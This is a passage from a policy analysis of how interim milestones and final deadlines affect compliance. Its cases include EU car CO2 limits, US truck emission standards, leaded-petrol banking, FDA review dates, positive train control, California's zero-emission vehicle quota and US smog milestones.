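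The comparison is suggestive at best. None of these studies randomly assigned students within one course to marks or feedback, and the two main studies differ in year group, assignments and teaching. Gao and Sakhnini's students were also learning online during the pandemic. Other results that Gao and Sakhnini review don't fit neatly with the idea that marks are what works. Extra credit made no significant difference to when students in one introductory course started or finished, while email reminders, which carried no marks, produced more early and fewer late submissions in a data structures course. On this evidence, advisory steps can change when people start, but the case that binding steps improve the result rests mainly on one course.

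### From students to firms and states

Companies employ planners to prevent the mistakes that Bisin and Hyndman's students made. For standard equipment, contractors can quote a price and a delivery date, so managers need less outside discipline and are less likely to miss a step by misjudging the work. A company that has to invent its equipment is more like the students, because nobody can tell it how long the job will take.

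Late compliance doesn't show that a firm is procrastinating either. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person with no present bias and a person who discounts everything after today by 30% finish at almost the same times, because the effort the task takes varies differently for each. A regulator that sees most plants comply in the last month therefore can't tell from the dates alone whether their owners are present-biased.

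Hyndman and Bisin's participants lost $2 for each day they were late and could not appeal. But a firm can have its lawyers dispute whether it is late or ask for an extension, and it can keep the money it would have spent while the dispute continues.

The students had no reason to expect the experimenters to waive the deadline if everybody missed it, so these experiments can't test hold-up. The students were also in a different position from governments, which may be able to rewrite the law that binds them. Before the first step is due, an election may replace the people who agreed to the steps.

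## Measured behaviour of firms and agencies under dated rules

Firms and agencies leave public records of what they sold, emitted or approved before and after a legal date. None of the main studies of those records compares identical rules with and without interim steps, so they can't show directly which design achieves more. They do show how firms behave as a step approaches, and how much of the response is real.

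### Steps in Europe's limits on car emissions

The European Union (EU) has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars since 2010. Since 2012 each manufacturer has had its own binding limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and pays a fine if its average exceeds it. The limits stay level for several years and then drop. Each drop is a binding interim milestone on the way to 2035, when the law requires new cars to emit nothing.

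The table gives averages and limits in grams per kilometre (g/km). The EU switched in 2021 to a more realistic laboratory test that gives higher readings, so the 2020 limit of 95 g/km became about 115 g/km.

| Year | Test | Average of new cars | Fleet-wide limit | Fully electric share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | old | 118 | 130 | 0.4% |
| 2019 | old | 122 | 130 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | old | 107.5 | 95 | 6.2% |
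| 2020 | new | 130 | n/a | 6.2% |
| 2021 | new | 114.1 | 115.1 | 10.1% |
| 2023 | new | 106.4 | 115.1 | 15.5% |
| 2024 | new | 106.7 | 115.1 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | new | 96.7 | 93.6 | 18.9% |

Average CO2 emissions from new cars rose or stayed flat before each cut in the limit. Transport & Environment (2021), a campaign group, calculates that they grew by about 1.2% a year from 2017 to 2019. They then fell by 12% in 2020. The European Commission called this by far the largest yearly fall since the standards began, in *CO2 emissions from new cars in Europe plummeted in 2020* (2022). The European Environment Agency, which collects the data, reported a slight increase in 2024 and noted that emissions had also risen in 2019, the last year before the previous cut. It recorded a fall of 10 g in 2025, the first year of the new limit.

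Carmakers had a reason to hold back electric car sales until January 2025, when those sales would count towards a new emissions limit, because they were already meeting the old one in December 2024. Transport & Environment argues in *The drive to 2025* that carmakers cut emissions only when a target requires it and earn what they can from combustion engines in the meantime. Four months before the 2020 limit began, the group had found carmakers only halfway to meeting it.

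But carmakers did make some progress that no step required. The average fell by nearly 8 g between 2021 and 2023 while the limit stayed the same, and by 2024 the industry had covered about 39% of the distance to the 2025 limit. National conditions also matter. According to *European Vehicle Market Statistics* (2025), from the research group International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the German average rose from 106 g in 2022 to 117 g in 2024. Germany accounts for about a quarter of the EU's new cars, so this rise added nearly 3 g to the EU average. The EU limits can't fully explain the rise, because they were the same everywhere and did not change in those years.

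If the average CO2 emissions of new cars had fallen in a straight line from the 2021 limit to the 2025 limit instead of staying flat for years, they would have been about 99 g/km in 2024, or 7.7 g/km lower than they were. Europeans drive each car about 11,300 km a year and bought 10.7 million new ones in 2024, so those cars emit roughly 0.9 million tonnes more CO2 a year than they would have on the straight line, and will for as long as people drive them.

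The records can't separate the effect of the steps from the effects of other changes in the same years. The Commission attributes the 2020 fall to both the stricter limit and the electric-car subsidies in national pandemic recovery programmes. A second sharp fall in 2025 makes coincidence less likely, though batteries and car models also improved in between.

### How much of the fall was real

The limits apply to emissions measured in a laboratory. The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, found that laboratory emissions fell by 16% between 2009 and 2019 but emissions on the road fell by less than 7%. Manufacturers had exploited loopholes in the old test, and the gap between the two measures grew from 17% to about 38%. The industry still met the fleet-wide target every year up to 2019, after missing it in the first three years. The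 theory of milestones predicts this danger, that firms will produce whatever the regulator measures.

Since 2020, road emissions have fallen steadily because of electric cars. Emissions from combustion engines have hardly fallen, because cars have become heavier and more powerful. Plug-in hybrids, which have a battery and a combustion engine, emitted 39.6 g in the laboratory and 139.4 g on the road in the Commission's 2021 data, because drivers charge them less often than the test assumes.

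The 2020 step was also less strict than the headline limit. New cars averaged 107.5 g against a limit of 95, yet only six manufacturers and two groups of manufacturers were fined, about €510 million in total. The law let each manufacturer exclude its highest-emitting 5% of cars that year, and it counted every very clean car as more than one. If a company sells nine petrol cars at 120 g and one electric car, its true average is 108 g, but counting the electric car twice lowers the average to 98 g. The auditors estimate that such provisions saved manufacturers up to €13 billion in fines in 2020.

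In 2021 the allowance for the dirtiest cars ended, and most manufacturers had already used up their extra credit for clean ones. Emissions fell by another 12.5%, according to the European Environment Agency. Manufacturers in effect faced two smaller steps a year apart instead of the single 2020 step in the law.

### Averaging, and the 2030 and 2035 targets

In May 2025, five months after the new limit took effect, the EU agreed to let manufacturers meet it on average over 2025, 2026 and 2027 instead of in each year. The European Parliament's *CO2 emissions* explains that a company can make up an excess in one year by outperforming the target in a later one. There is no cap on this borrowing within the three years.

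Emissions fell sharply in 2025 anyway. The average was still 3 g above the fleet-wide limit, so cars sold in 2026 and 2027 would have to average about 92 g to make up the difference. ICCT's *European Market Monitor* (2026) puts BMW at 89 g after adjustments and Ford at 105 g, each against a limit of 93 g. Ford would have to average 87 g over the next two years. That looks possible, since its cars registered in December 2025 averaged 81 g, although one month is limited evidence. Ford could also join a pool, a group of manufacturers that the EU treats as one, with a company well below its limit, such as Tesla, which was 91 g under.

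The 2025 figures are poor evidence of the effect of averaging, because manufacturers had planned their 2025 models before they knew about the averaging rule. The next two years will show whether companies that exceeded their targets in 2025 make up the excess or ask for another change to the rules.

The later targets are now in doubt too. Current law requires cuts from 2021 levels of 55% for cars and 50% for vans by 2030, and 100% by 2035. The European Parliament's *CO2 emission performance standards for new light duty vehicles and vehicle labelling* summarises a Commission proposal that would weaken the 2035 targets, with a 90% cut for cars, and lower the 2030 target for vans to 40%.

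On 4 November 2026, Parliament's environment committee voted to go further, as Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) reported. According to Yeni Şafak's *EU Parliament panel backs lower 2035 car emissions target*, the committee voted 48 to 30 for an 87.5% cut, which would leave a limit of about 14 g/km instead of zero. Credits for using low-carbon European steel could count for another 7.5 points. The committee would also lower the 2030 van target to 35% and count each small electric car made in the EU as 1.4 cars, reviving the kind of credit that did most to reduce the fines in 2020.

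The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 and would then have to negotiate with national governments. In mid-2026 those governments still had issues to settle in the Council (Council of the EU, 2026). The 100% target remains the law until Parliament and the governments agree, but a manufacturer deciding now what to build in 2035 has to guess which figure will apply.

### Buying ahead of a rule

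A European carmaker has to meet an average across all the cars it sells in a year. Other rules, such as American emission standards for heavy trucks, apply to each product made after a certain date, so buyers can avoid them by buying early. Truck operators have reason to do this because they expect engines built to the new standard to cost more, and an engine built before the date may stay on the road for years under the old standard.

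Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, studied the truck emissions standard that took effect in 2007. They modelled when operators buy new trucks and retire old ones if they know prices are about to rise, and then tested the predictions against actual sales. Sales rose sharply just before the standard took effect and fell by about the same amount afterwards. The researchers estimate that operators brought forward just over 31,000 purchases.

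The matching fall shows that operators bought trucks earlier but did not buy more of them. Such a rule is easy to misjudge, because comparing sales in the months just before and just after the date counts the same trucks twice, once as a gain before the rule and once as a loss after it. The actual harm to the public was that 31,000 trucks went onto the road with dirtier engines than they would have had a few months later. The result identifies the shift in timing around one date and does not show what operators would have done under a more gradual rule.

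Evidence on other dates is mixed. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied North American truck production from 1992 to 2003 and found a rise of 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier diesel standard, but could not rule out other uncertainties as a cause. NADA, a lobby group for vehicle dealers, cites a survey that put early purchases before the 2007 standard at 104,077, more than three times Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's estimate, though dealers who oppose new standards have an interest in a high figure.

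The consultancy ERM (2022) compared the heavy-truck industry with makers of cars and light trucks around the introduction of four standards between 2004 and 2014, and found no effect on manufacturing jobs. This is consistent with the sales figures, because a factory can meet a few months of high demand with overtime and keep the same staff when orders drop.

Smaller steps should reduce the damage from buying ahead. Suppose an operator will buy a truck one month early for every $1,000 it saves. If a single step adds $10,000 to the price, operators buy ten months' worth of trucks before the date, and those trucks lack the whole improvement. If the regulator splits the same improvement into two steps of $5,000, a few years apart, five months' worth of trucks lack half of it each time. The total loss is half as large, and four equal steps would cut it to a quarter. In a summary for MIT, Rittenhouse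 and Zaragoza-Watkins say that some anticipation should be expected wherever a rule changes abruptly and people can choose when to act, which suggests that the same reasoning extends beyond trucks.

### Credit for early cuts in leaded petrol

European carmakers gained nothing under the rules by selling extra electric cars in 2024. US refineries, however, received credit for cutting lead early when the United States removed most of it from petrol.

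The EPA began limiting lead in petrol in 1973, with a target of 0.5 grams per gallon that large refineries had to reach by 1980 and small ones by 1982. Refineries could average this over all their petrol, including unleaded, so as unleaded sales grew, they could meet the target without taking any more lead out of their leaded petrol. In 1982 the agency prevented this by setting a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. In 1985 it lowered that limit to 0.50 grams from July and 0.10 grams from January 1986.

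Refineries added lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking, and two cuts in the lead limit within a year gave them little time to find other ways to do it. The EPA therefore let refineries bank lead rights, which they could already trade. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed during 1985 could save the difference and use or sell it until the end of 1987.

For example, a refinery that makes 10 million gallons of leaded petrol a quarter may use 11 million grams of lead in spring 1985. If it uses only 6 million, it banks 5 million. From January 1986 its allowance falls to 1 million grams a quarter, but it can draw on the banked lead to use 3 million a quarter for another seven and a half months while it finishes converting its equipment. Over the whole period it uses no more lead than the limits allow, and some of the reduction comes earlier.

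Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, conclude that the programme met its environmental goals, and sooner because of banking. They estimate that the permit system saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar policies without trading or banking. Every refinery had access to the system, so they had to calculate what the cuts would have cost without it. Their estimate also combines the savings from trading and banking, while only banking is relevant to the timing of steps.

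The lead programme is a favourable case for banking. Refineries already knew how to make petrol with less lead, and inspectors could calculate its lead content from production records. The banking period was also short and had a fixed end. Unlike Europe's averaging rule, the programme required refineries to make early reductions before they could exceed a later limit.

### Agencies working to review dates

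Decision deadlines raise a different problem, because an official can meet one by deciding with less care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promises to decide on 90% of applications for new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the agency to meet those dates, so they are advisory in the sense used here. They still seem to have had a strong effect. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, although the agency also began collecting fees from drug companies in those years, which let it hire more reviewers.

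Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that got more time. The simplest explanation is that reviewers rushed, but they may also approve the clear cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the end. In that case, the drugs approved near the deadline would have had more problems under any schedule.

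Calendar dates help to separate the two explanations. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of drug approvals come in December, when an even spread would put about 8% in each month. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines like the end of the year also cause more hospitalisations and deaths than other drugs approved in the same year for the same kind of disease. Ending a review in December does not itself make a drug riskier, so this pattern points more clearly to rushed work. It also shows that a date with no legal force can distort decisions if officials want to finish pending work by then.

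Patent examiners work to quotas, and government inspectors have found that examiners often submit many reviews immediately before a deadline. In 2011 the US Patent and Trademark Office changed its incentives to spread the work more evenly. Frakes and Wasserman (2024) used this change in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* to study what happens when an employer moves away from discrete quotas. Their data cover more than 7 million applications filed between 2001 and 2022, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Deadline Effects on Productivity*.

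Frakes and Wasserman see a trade-off between the two systems. A quota with a deadline leaves room to procrastinate. Continuous pressure can reduce the last-minute rush but may take away flexibility that improves quality, such as the freedom to spend an extra week on a hard application and catch up on easy ones. Of the studies here, theirs comes closest to comparing two schedules for the same job. But both schedules set the pace of routine work that repeats every two weeks, so neither resembles a single distant deadline for a large project.

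### Voluntary targets that ended in 2020

Many companies set themselves targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, usually with an end date and no legal force. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tracked the outcomes of targets that ended in 2020. Of 1,041 companies with such a target, 88 (9%) missed it. The targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared without a reported outcome. The remaining 633 (61%) met theirs.

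The failure rate is 39% if all the companies that stopped reporting are assumed to have missed their targets, and 12% if only companies with a known outcome are counted. The companies that stopped reporting probably did worse than the rest, since a company that has met its target has good reason to announce it. The pandemic also cut travel and production in 2020, which helped some companies reach targets they might otherwise have missed.

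Missing a target had almost no consequences. The media covered only three of the 88 companies that missed. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in how the media wrote about those companies, in their environmental ratings, or in the number of environmental proposals from their shareholders. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an account of an earlier version of the work on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also reports no significant change in share prices or trading volumes. Yet when the same companies first announced their targets, their ratings and press coverage improved.

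Neither the FDA's review dates nor companies' emissions targets had legal force. But a drug company notices the day after the FDA misses a review date, and it has a great deal of money at stake. Nobody outside a company is waiting for its emissions to reach a certain figure, and an outsider has to search old reports to find out whether they did. An advisory date seems to affect behaviour when a particular party is watching for it and can complain.

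The study can't show whether binding targets would have worked better, or whether interim milestones would have made it harder to drop a target quietly. Companies chose their own targets, and many presumably chose figures they expected to reach, so the 61% success rate may reflect easy goals more than effort.

The number of voluntary targets keeps growing. Jones (2026) found in *Emission Impossible*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, that 84% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000. Jones considers many of those targets at risk.

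## Programmes that changed their schedule midway

Some regulators have changed a programme's schedule midway while the industry and the goal stayed the same. These cases allow a closer comparison than studies of different firms under different rules. Congress added binding steps to its deadlines for railway safety and city smog, and California removed them from its quota for electric cars. The EU changed its rules for medical devices and renewable energy in more complicated ways. In each case other things changed along with the schedule, and they may explain the result equally well.

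### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control is a communications system that slows or stops trains to prevent certain accidents, such as collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains running into a work zone. In 2008, after several accidents, Congress ordered railroads to have it working on certain main lines by 31 December 2015. In August 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration (2015), which regulates railway safety, reported that most railroads would miss the deadline.

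The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 29 railroads when they would finish. According to GAO's *Positive Train Control*, 20 expected to be one to five years late and three could not give a date. Only five, all commuter or small freight lines, expected to have the system working on their own tracks in time. The remaining railroad was exempt because its trains run slowly. The railroads filed annual reports before 2015, but these often left out the problems they were having, so the regulator couldn't use them to track individual companies.

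The delay had technical causes. The developers of a major component for the largest railroads were behind schedule, and smaller railroads had few suppliers to choose from. The equipment also has to work across companies, so one late company can delay the rest. One large freight railroad had 260 others running trains on its tracks and had to work out which of them needed to install the equipment.

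The episode also looks like hold-up. Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension* reported that major freight railroads stepped up their pressure on Congress in September 2015. Congress extended the deadline with two months left. Both explanations can be true, since a railroad with a real technical problem has less reason to solve it quickly if it expects more time. The delay mattered for safety. Safety experts said the system would have prevented the May 2015 derailment of a passenger train in Philadelphia, which killed eight people and injured more than 200.

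The new law moved the final date to the end of 2018 and added steps. Each railroad had to file a revised plan that stated, for example, the calendar years in which it would acquire the radio frequencies it needed (U.S. Code, 2018). The regulator's chief warned that a railroad that had not filed a plan by 27 January 2016 could face a penalty of at least $5,000 a day, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Warn Railroads About New Safety Deadline*. The regulator also began asking for monthly progress updates.

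A railroad could get two more years, to the end of 2020, only if it had met certain conditions by the end of 2018. One condition, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, was that the railroad had installed all its hardware. GAO notes that the regulator had to grant the extension to any railroad that met the conditions and asked for it.

The regulator enforced the interim milestones. In 2017 it fined some railroads for missing hardware milestones they had scheduled themselves, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Firms that choose their own dates tend to choose late ones, as Senkov's model of startups and investors predicts, but here Congress had fixed the outer limits.

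The table shows the share of the required network on which the system was working. The 2016 figures are for track and the later ones for route miles.

| Date | Freight | Passenger | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 12% | 23% | |
| December 2016 | 16% | 24% | |
| September 2017 | 45% | 24% | |
| March 2019 | | | 83%, about 48,050 miles |
| June 2019 | | | 87%, about 50,300 miles |
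| December 2019 | | | 96.3% |
| December 2020 | | | 100%, 57,536 miles |

The freight railroads made most of the early progress. The passenger lines stayed at about 24% through most of 2017, although their steps had the same legal force. By September 2017, twelve railroads had installed all their hardware and another twelve had installed less than half. GAO found that 14 commuter railroads planned to begin field tests less than a year before the 2018 deadline, although the regulator estimated that such tests take at least a year.

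Yet all 41 railroads met the law's requirements by the end of 2018, according to METRO Magazine's *PTC now operating on 48K plus miles, according to FRA report* (2019). The regulator's discretion may have helped, because the agency could accept other evidence from a commuter railroad in place of a trial in regular service. The Federal Railroad Administration (2019) told the Senate that the system was running on 87% of the network in June 2019, and it later reported 96.3% for the end of that year (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020). The last 2,100 miles or so took almost all of 2020. The agency announced that the work was complete on 29 December, two days before the deadline (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020).

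Public money is one rival explanation. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Progress on Positive Train Control Implementation* (2017) lists more than $716 million in grants, a loan of nearly $1 billion for two New York commuter lines, and another $199 million that it was about to award. More than half of the $716 million came from the 2009 stimulus law, so railroads had been promised much of that money before the steps existed. But the loan and the later grants helped the commuter lines that were furthest behind. The regulator also put more staff on the programme in the same years.

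In 2015 most railroads expected to finish between 2016 and 2020, and the last one finished in 2020. Judged against those forecasts, the new steps didn't speed up the work, though they may have kept it from slipping further. But the railroads made the forecasts while the industry was asking for more time, so they had a reason to overstate how long the work would take. If they could have finished by 2018, the extension gave them two years they didn't need.

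### California's quota for electric cars

California set interim targets and later dropped them. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to make cars with no exhaust emissions at least 2% of their sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The rule did not specify a technology, but only battery cars could meet it at the time.

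The board reviewed the rule every two years. For the 1996 review it appointed four battery experts, who concluded that advanced batteries would not be on the market until 2000 or 2001. The lead-acid batteries available in 1998 gave a short range and wore out quickly. According to one comment to the board, General Motors' electric car had a range of 60 to 70 miles and cost two to three times as much as a similar petrol car.

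In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board removed its zero-emission vehicle requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003. Its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (1996) explains that the launch could "poison" the market if thousands of buyers had bad experiences with early electric cars, and that reversing course after a failed launch would set the programme back by far more than five years.

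The board estimated that the 5% step would have required about 50,000 electric cars in 2001. At the same level of sales, the 2% step would have required about 20,000 a year, so the five years of steps that the board removed came to some 160,000 cars. In exchange, the carmakers signed agreements to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide, which would make up for the lost smog reductions, and to continue their battery research. The California Air Resources Board's *Updated Informative Digest* says they also agreed to put more than 1,800 cars with advanced batteries on the state's roads between 1998 and 2000.

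Critics objected that the board could have softened the steps without repealing them. The board's own evidence partly supports this objection. Confidential figures from the seven carmakers suggested that they could build over 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998, about 70% of what the 2% step required. They could therefore have built enough cars for a 1% step, though the cars might not have sold. Other critics accused the car and oil industries of an organised campaign to discredit electric cars. The board replied that it had relied on its own assessment of the technology.

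Without the interim steps, carmakers had to go from almost no electric cars to 10% of sales in a single year. The California Air Resources Board first let them meet part of this with very clean petrol cars, as long as 4% of their sales were zero-emission cars. Its staff estimated that carmakers would still need about 22,000 full-size electric cars in 2003 to meet the rest. The board voted unanimously in 2000 to keep the mandate, according to its *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. Only about 2,300 electric cars were on the state's roads then, nearly all because of the 1996 agreements.

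The board weakened the rule within months. In January 2001 it let hybrids and similar cars fill half of the 4%, and it counted each electric car sold in 2001 or 2002 as four. It also raised the total quota in stages, from 10% to 16% by 2018, which made the schedule more back-loaded. General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued. Their legal argument came from the hybrid credits, which the board had introduced to make the rule easier to meet. The credits depended on fuel economy, which only the national government may regulate under federal law, so in June 2002 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the new rules for 2003 and 2004 cars.

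In April 2003 the California Air Resources Board moved the start of the requirement to 2005 and offered carmakers another route. If all the large companies took it, they would together have to build 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars between 2005 and 2008. They could meet the rest of the requirement with hybrids and clean petrol cars. The board's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) reports that just over 4,000 battery cars were placed in the state from 1998 to 2003. The original schedule would have required about 100,000 in 2003 alone.

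California therefore relied on an end date alone after 1996, and this failed. Interim steps might have failed too, because a second panel reported in 2000 that batteries were still far too expensive. The 1996 change weakened the early warning that steps can give, since no carmaker could be in breach before 2003. The agreements still gave the board a demonstration fleet, and it kept its regular reviews, so it knew about the battery problem well before 2003. But it had no smaller legal duty to enforce while the larger one was out of reach.

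Researchers disagree about how much the quota achieved. Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, cite patent counts by Burke and colleagues, in which American patents on electric vehicles were falling by about one a year before 1991 and rose by an average of 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. Battery developers told the 1995 panel that the quota had been crucial in attracting outside investors. Another study they cite found that patents on pure battery cars tapered off in the late 1990s, while patents on hybrids and fuel cells kept climbing. This could mean that the early steps had driven battery research and the 1996 change weakened it, or that engineers found batteries harder to improve. Japan and France were also funding electric cars in those years for their own reasons.

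The Public Policy Institute of California (2007), a non-partisan research group, was less positive, concluding that the quota had done little to improve the cost or performance of battery cars and that the repeated changes had sent uncertain signals to business. Vergis and Mehta add that in some cases companies invested too much because they expected the rule to stay as it was. When a regulator drops a step, firms that prepared for it early lose money to rivals that waited, and they will be slower to prepare next time.

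California's steps might have lasted if they had included an intermediate technology. A former General Motors official argued that by insisting on zero emissions, the board skipped hybrids, the more natural next stage. Each step required more units of the finished technology, so a company that could not solve the battery problem could not meet any of them.

McConnell, Leard and Kardos (2019), in *California's Evolving Zero Emission Vehicle Program*, propose a "safety valve" instead. A carmaker that fell short could buy credits from the state at a set price. At $5,000 a credit, for example, a company 1,000 credits short would pay $5 million, and the requirement would stay in place. The board would not have to choose between fining a whole industry and cutting the quota. But if it set the price too low, carmakers would buy credits instead of building zero-emission cars.

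### Dates and steps for cleaner city air

Congress moved in the opposite direction on smog, adding interim steps to what had been end dates alone. After cities missed the first dates under the 1970 clean-air law, Congress set new ones in 1977. States had to submit plans in 1979 and meet the air quality standards by the end of 1982, or by the end of 1987 for places with serious problems with carbon monoxide or ozone, the main ingredient of smog. GAO explained at the time that a state that missed a date risked a ban on building large new sources of pollution.

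Many cities also missed the 1987 deadline. GAO's *Air Pollution* attributed some of this to science and the weather, but it also found that many areas had not carried out or enforced their planned controls, and that the EPA had not used its powers to make them do so. The EPA then proposed a programme that would in effect give some areas more time without the building ban, although it had no authority to extend the deadlines. It was reluctant to impose the ban because the penalty was so severe.

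GAO's *Air Pollution* (1988) recommended that Congress group cities by how bad their smog was, set a deadline for each group, and state clearly when sanctions would apply. Congress did so in 1990. It created five classes, with deadlines from 1993 for the mildest to 2010 for the worst, and set interim targets for areas with later deadlines. Those areas had to cut the vapours that form smog by 15% between 1990 and November 1996, and then by an average of 3% a year, with a check every three years. From 1996 they could also count cuts in nitrogen oxides, the other main ingredient of smog, towards their targets.

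The cuts had to offset any growth in emissions as well as achieve the required reduction. A city that emitted 100 tons a day in 1990 and expected to reach 110 by 1996 without controls had to cut 25 tons a day to end at 85. If emissions without controls reached 120 instead, the same cuts would leave it at 95, and it would miss the milestone even if it did everything in its plan.

The law gave states 90 days to prove that they had met each milestone. According to PolicyRisk's reprint of *Title 42, §7511a*, a state with a serious problem that missed one had another 90 days to choose among moving the city into a stricter class, adding measures, and adopting an economic incentive programme. States that filed no adequate plan faced sanctions.

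EPA did use the threat of sanctions at first. In July 1996, its *Final Rule Making Findings of Failure To Submit Required State Implementation Plans* (1996) found that ten states and the District of Columbia had not submitted complete plans for nine areas. Sanctions would become mandatory 18 months after the finding. A state could stop the clock by filing the missing plan, so the threat pushed states to submit plans rather than to reduce emissions.

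*EPA and States Not Making Sufficient Progress in Reducing Ozone Precursor Emissions* (2004), by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, is the most detailed account of what happened next. It covers ten badly polluted areas. States submitted only 5 of the 14 plans for the first step on time, and only 3 of the 14 plans for the second step by mid-1997, even though the agency had given them more than two extra years for the second step. The agency gave no plan final approval within the legal limit of 18 months, and it approved many only after the cuts were due.

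The plans were often weak. In 23 of the 28, the auditors found signs that the area had not achieved the cuts on time. Atlanta's planners assumed that emissions would grow about half as fast as the city's population had been growing, and in 1996 Atlanta emitted 548 tons of the vapours a day against a target of 444. In Dallas, just over half of the first step depended on a vehicle inspection programme that Texas discontinued after it filed the plan. Washington relied on new federal rules on paints and other products for a fifth of its first step, but the agency issued them almost two years late. The agency let states count the cuts anyway, on the grounds that they should not suffer for its delay.

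Nobody properly checked whether states had met the milestones. The law required proof within 90 days, but states had 22 months to compile their emissions inventories. The agency's lawyers would not approve guidance that ignored the 90-day limit, its managers would not accept weaker evidence, and no official asked Congress to fix the conflict. Fourteen years after the law passed, the agency had still issued no rule on how to prove that a milestone had been met. Two states submitted three demonstrations between them, none of which measured emissions, and the agency's regional offices didn't review them.

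The auditors did the calculation themselves for 12 areas, using the national emissions inventory. Seven had missed the 15% cut in 1996, and eight had missed the 24% due by 1999, although two of these were within half a percentage point. The agency replied that the inventory measures yearly emissions while the steps concern summer days, and that the data were too poor for this purpose. The agency may well be right about individual cities, but its objection also means it had no good data for judging whether any area had complied.

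The agency went further in 1999 and extended the final date for some areas that received pollution from upwind, without moving them to a stricter class. It dropped the 3% steps for six of them. Opponents sued over three of the extensions. Federal courts overturned those for Baton Rouge and Washington and sent Atlanta's back to the agency, and all three areas moved to the stricter class in 2003. The extensions for Springfield in Massachusetts and for Greater Connecticut survived because nobody challenged them. In Dallas, the agency proposed an extension in 2001 but never made it final, so opponents had nothing to challenge in court. Although outsiders could enforce the 3% steps in court, in practice the steps were binding only in areas where somebody sued.

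By May 2004, 47 areas from the two mildest classes had met the ozone standard, and 50 areas across all classes had not. The deadline had already passed for 35 of those 50. Only four of the 25 worst areas had officially met the standard. After the agency adjusted for weather, ozone in 12 of 19 large problem areas had improved little or not at all since 1990. The controls had roughly offset the growth in people and traffic, which was an achievement but well short of a 3% annual reduction.

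The railway steps worked better partly because they were easier to check. The regulator could count radio towers and equipped locomotives every quarter, while officials estimate a city's emissions and revise the estimate whenever they improve their models. The smog steps also depended on the agency meeting its own deadlines. GAO found that of 338 duties due before April 2005 under the main parts of the 1990 law, the agency had completed 256 late, 94 of them by more than two years.

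### Medical devices and renewable energy in Europe

The EU attached conditions to an extension, much as the American railway law did. A 2017 regulation tightened the EU's safety rules for medical devices, and makers of most existing products needed a new certificate from an approved private assessor by May 2024. Too few makers were on course to get one in time. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Only makers that applied by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with an assessor by 26 September 2024 could use the extra time.

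The two conditions separate makers that intend to comply from those that are only waiting, and a regulator can verify each condition with a dated document. But a maker can meet them without improving its device, whereas an American railroad had to install its hardware. An assessor's backlog can also delay a maker that has done everything right. The final dates are in 2027 and 2028, so the outcome is not yet known. A large number of applications will show that the extension worked only if certificates follow.

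The EU changed both the legal force of its renewable energy targets and the steps towards them. A 2001 directive gave each country an advisory target for the share of its electricity to come from renewable sources in 2010, and most countries missed theirs. A 2009 directive set binding national targets for 2020, together equal to 20% of all the energy the EU uses. It also set a path towards them, at 20%, 30%, 45% and 65% of the required increase in successive two-year periods. The path was advisory, but a country that fell behind had to send the European Commission a new plan. More than a third of the increase was left for the last two years.

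The EU's renewable share reached about 22% in 2020, and France was the only country to miss its target. This looks like a success for a binding end date with an advisory path, though much cheaper solar panels and wind turbines also helped over the decade. So did the pandemic, which cut energy use in 2020 and raised the renewable share without any new capacity. Several countries also reached their targets by buying surplus from others on paper.

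The EU reversed the arrangement for 2030. The overall target, now 42.5%, binds the EU as a whole, while the national contributions are no longer binding. Each country instead has reference points of 18% of its planned increase by 2022, 43% by 2025 and 65% by 2027, and must take extra measures within a year if it falls below one. Countries therefore have a more definite duty to meet the reference points than to meet their final figures. Nobody will know until after 2030 whether this works better than the 2020 design.

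### Why the comparisons mislead

The table sets the changes beside the results.

| Programme | First schedule | Change | Outcome | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US train control | One date, 2015 | Yearly steps with fines; extra time only for those who met conditions in 2018 | Complete in December 2020 | Grants and loans; maturing technology; railroads had forecast 2016 to 2020 |
| California electric cars | 2%, 5% and 10% from 1998, 2001 and 2003 | Steps removed, 10% kept | Enforcement blocked, restart in 2005; about 4,000 cars by 2003 | Costly batteries; lawsuit over hybrid credits |
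| US city smog | End dates of 1982 and 1987 | 15% cut by 1996, then 3% a year | Most areas checked missed the steps; 50 had not met the standard by 2004 | Growth, weather, late federal rules, poor data |
| EU medical devices | One date, 2024 | Later dates only for those who applied and signed in 2024 | Open until 2027 and 2028 | Shortage of assessors |
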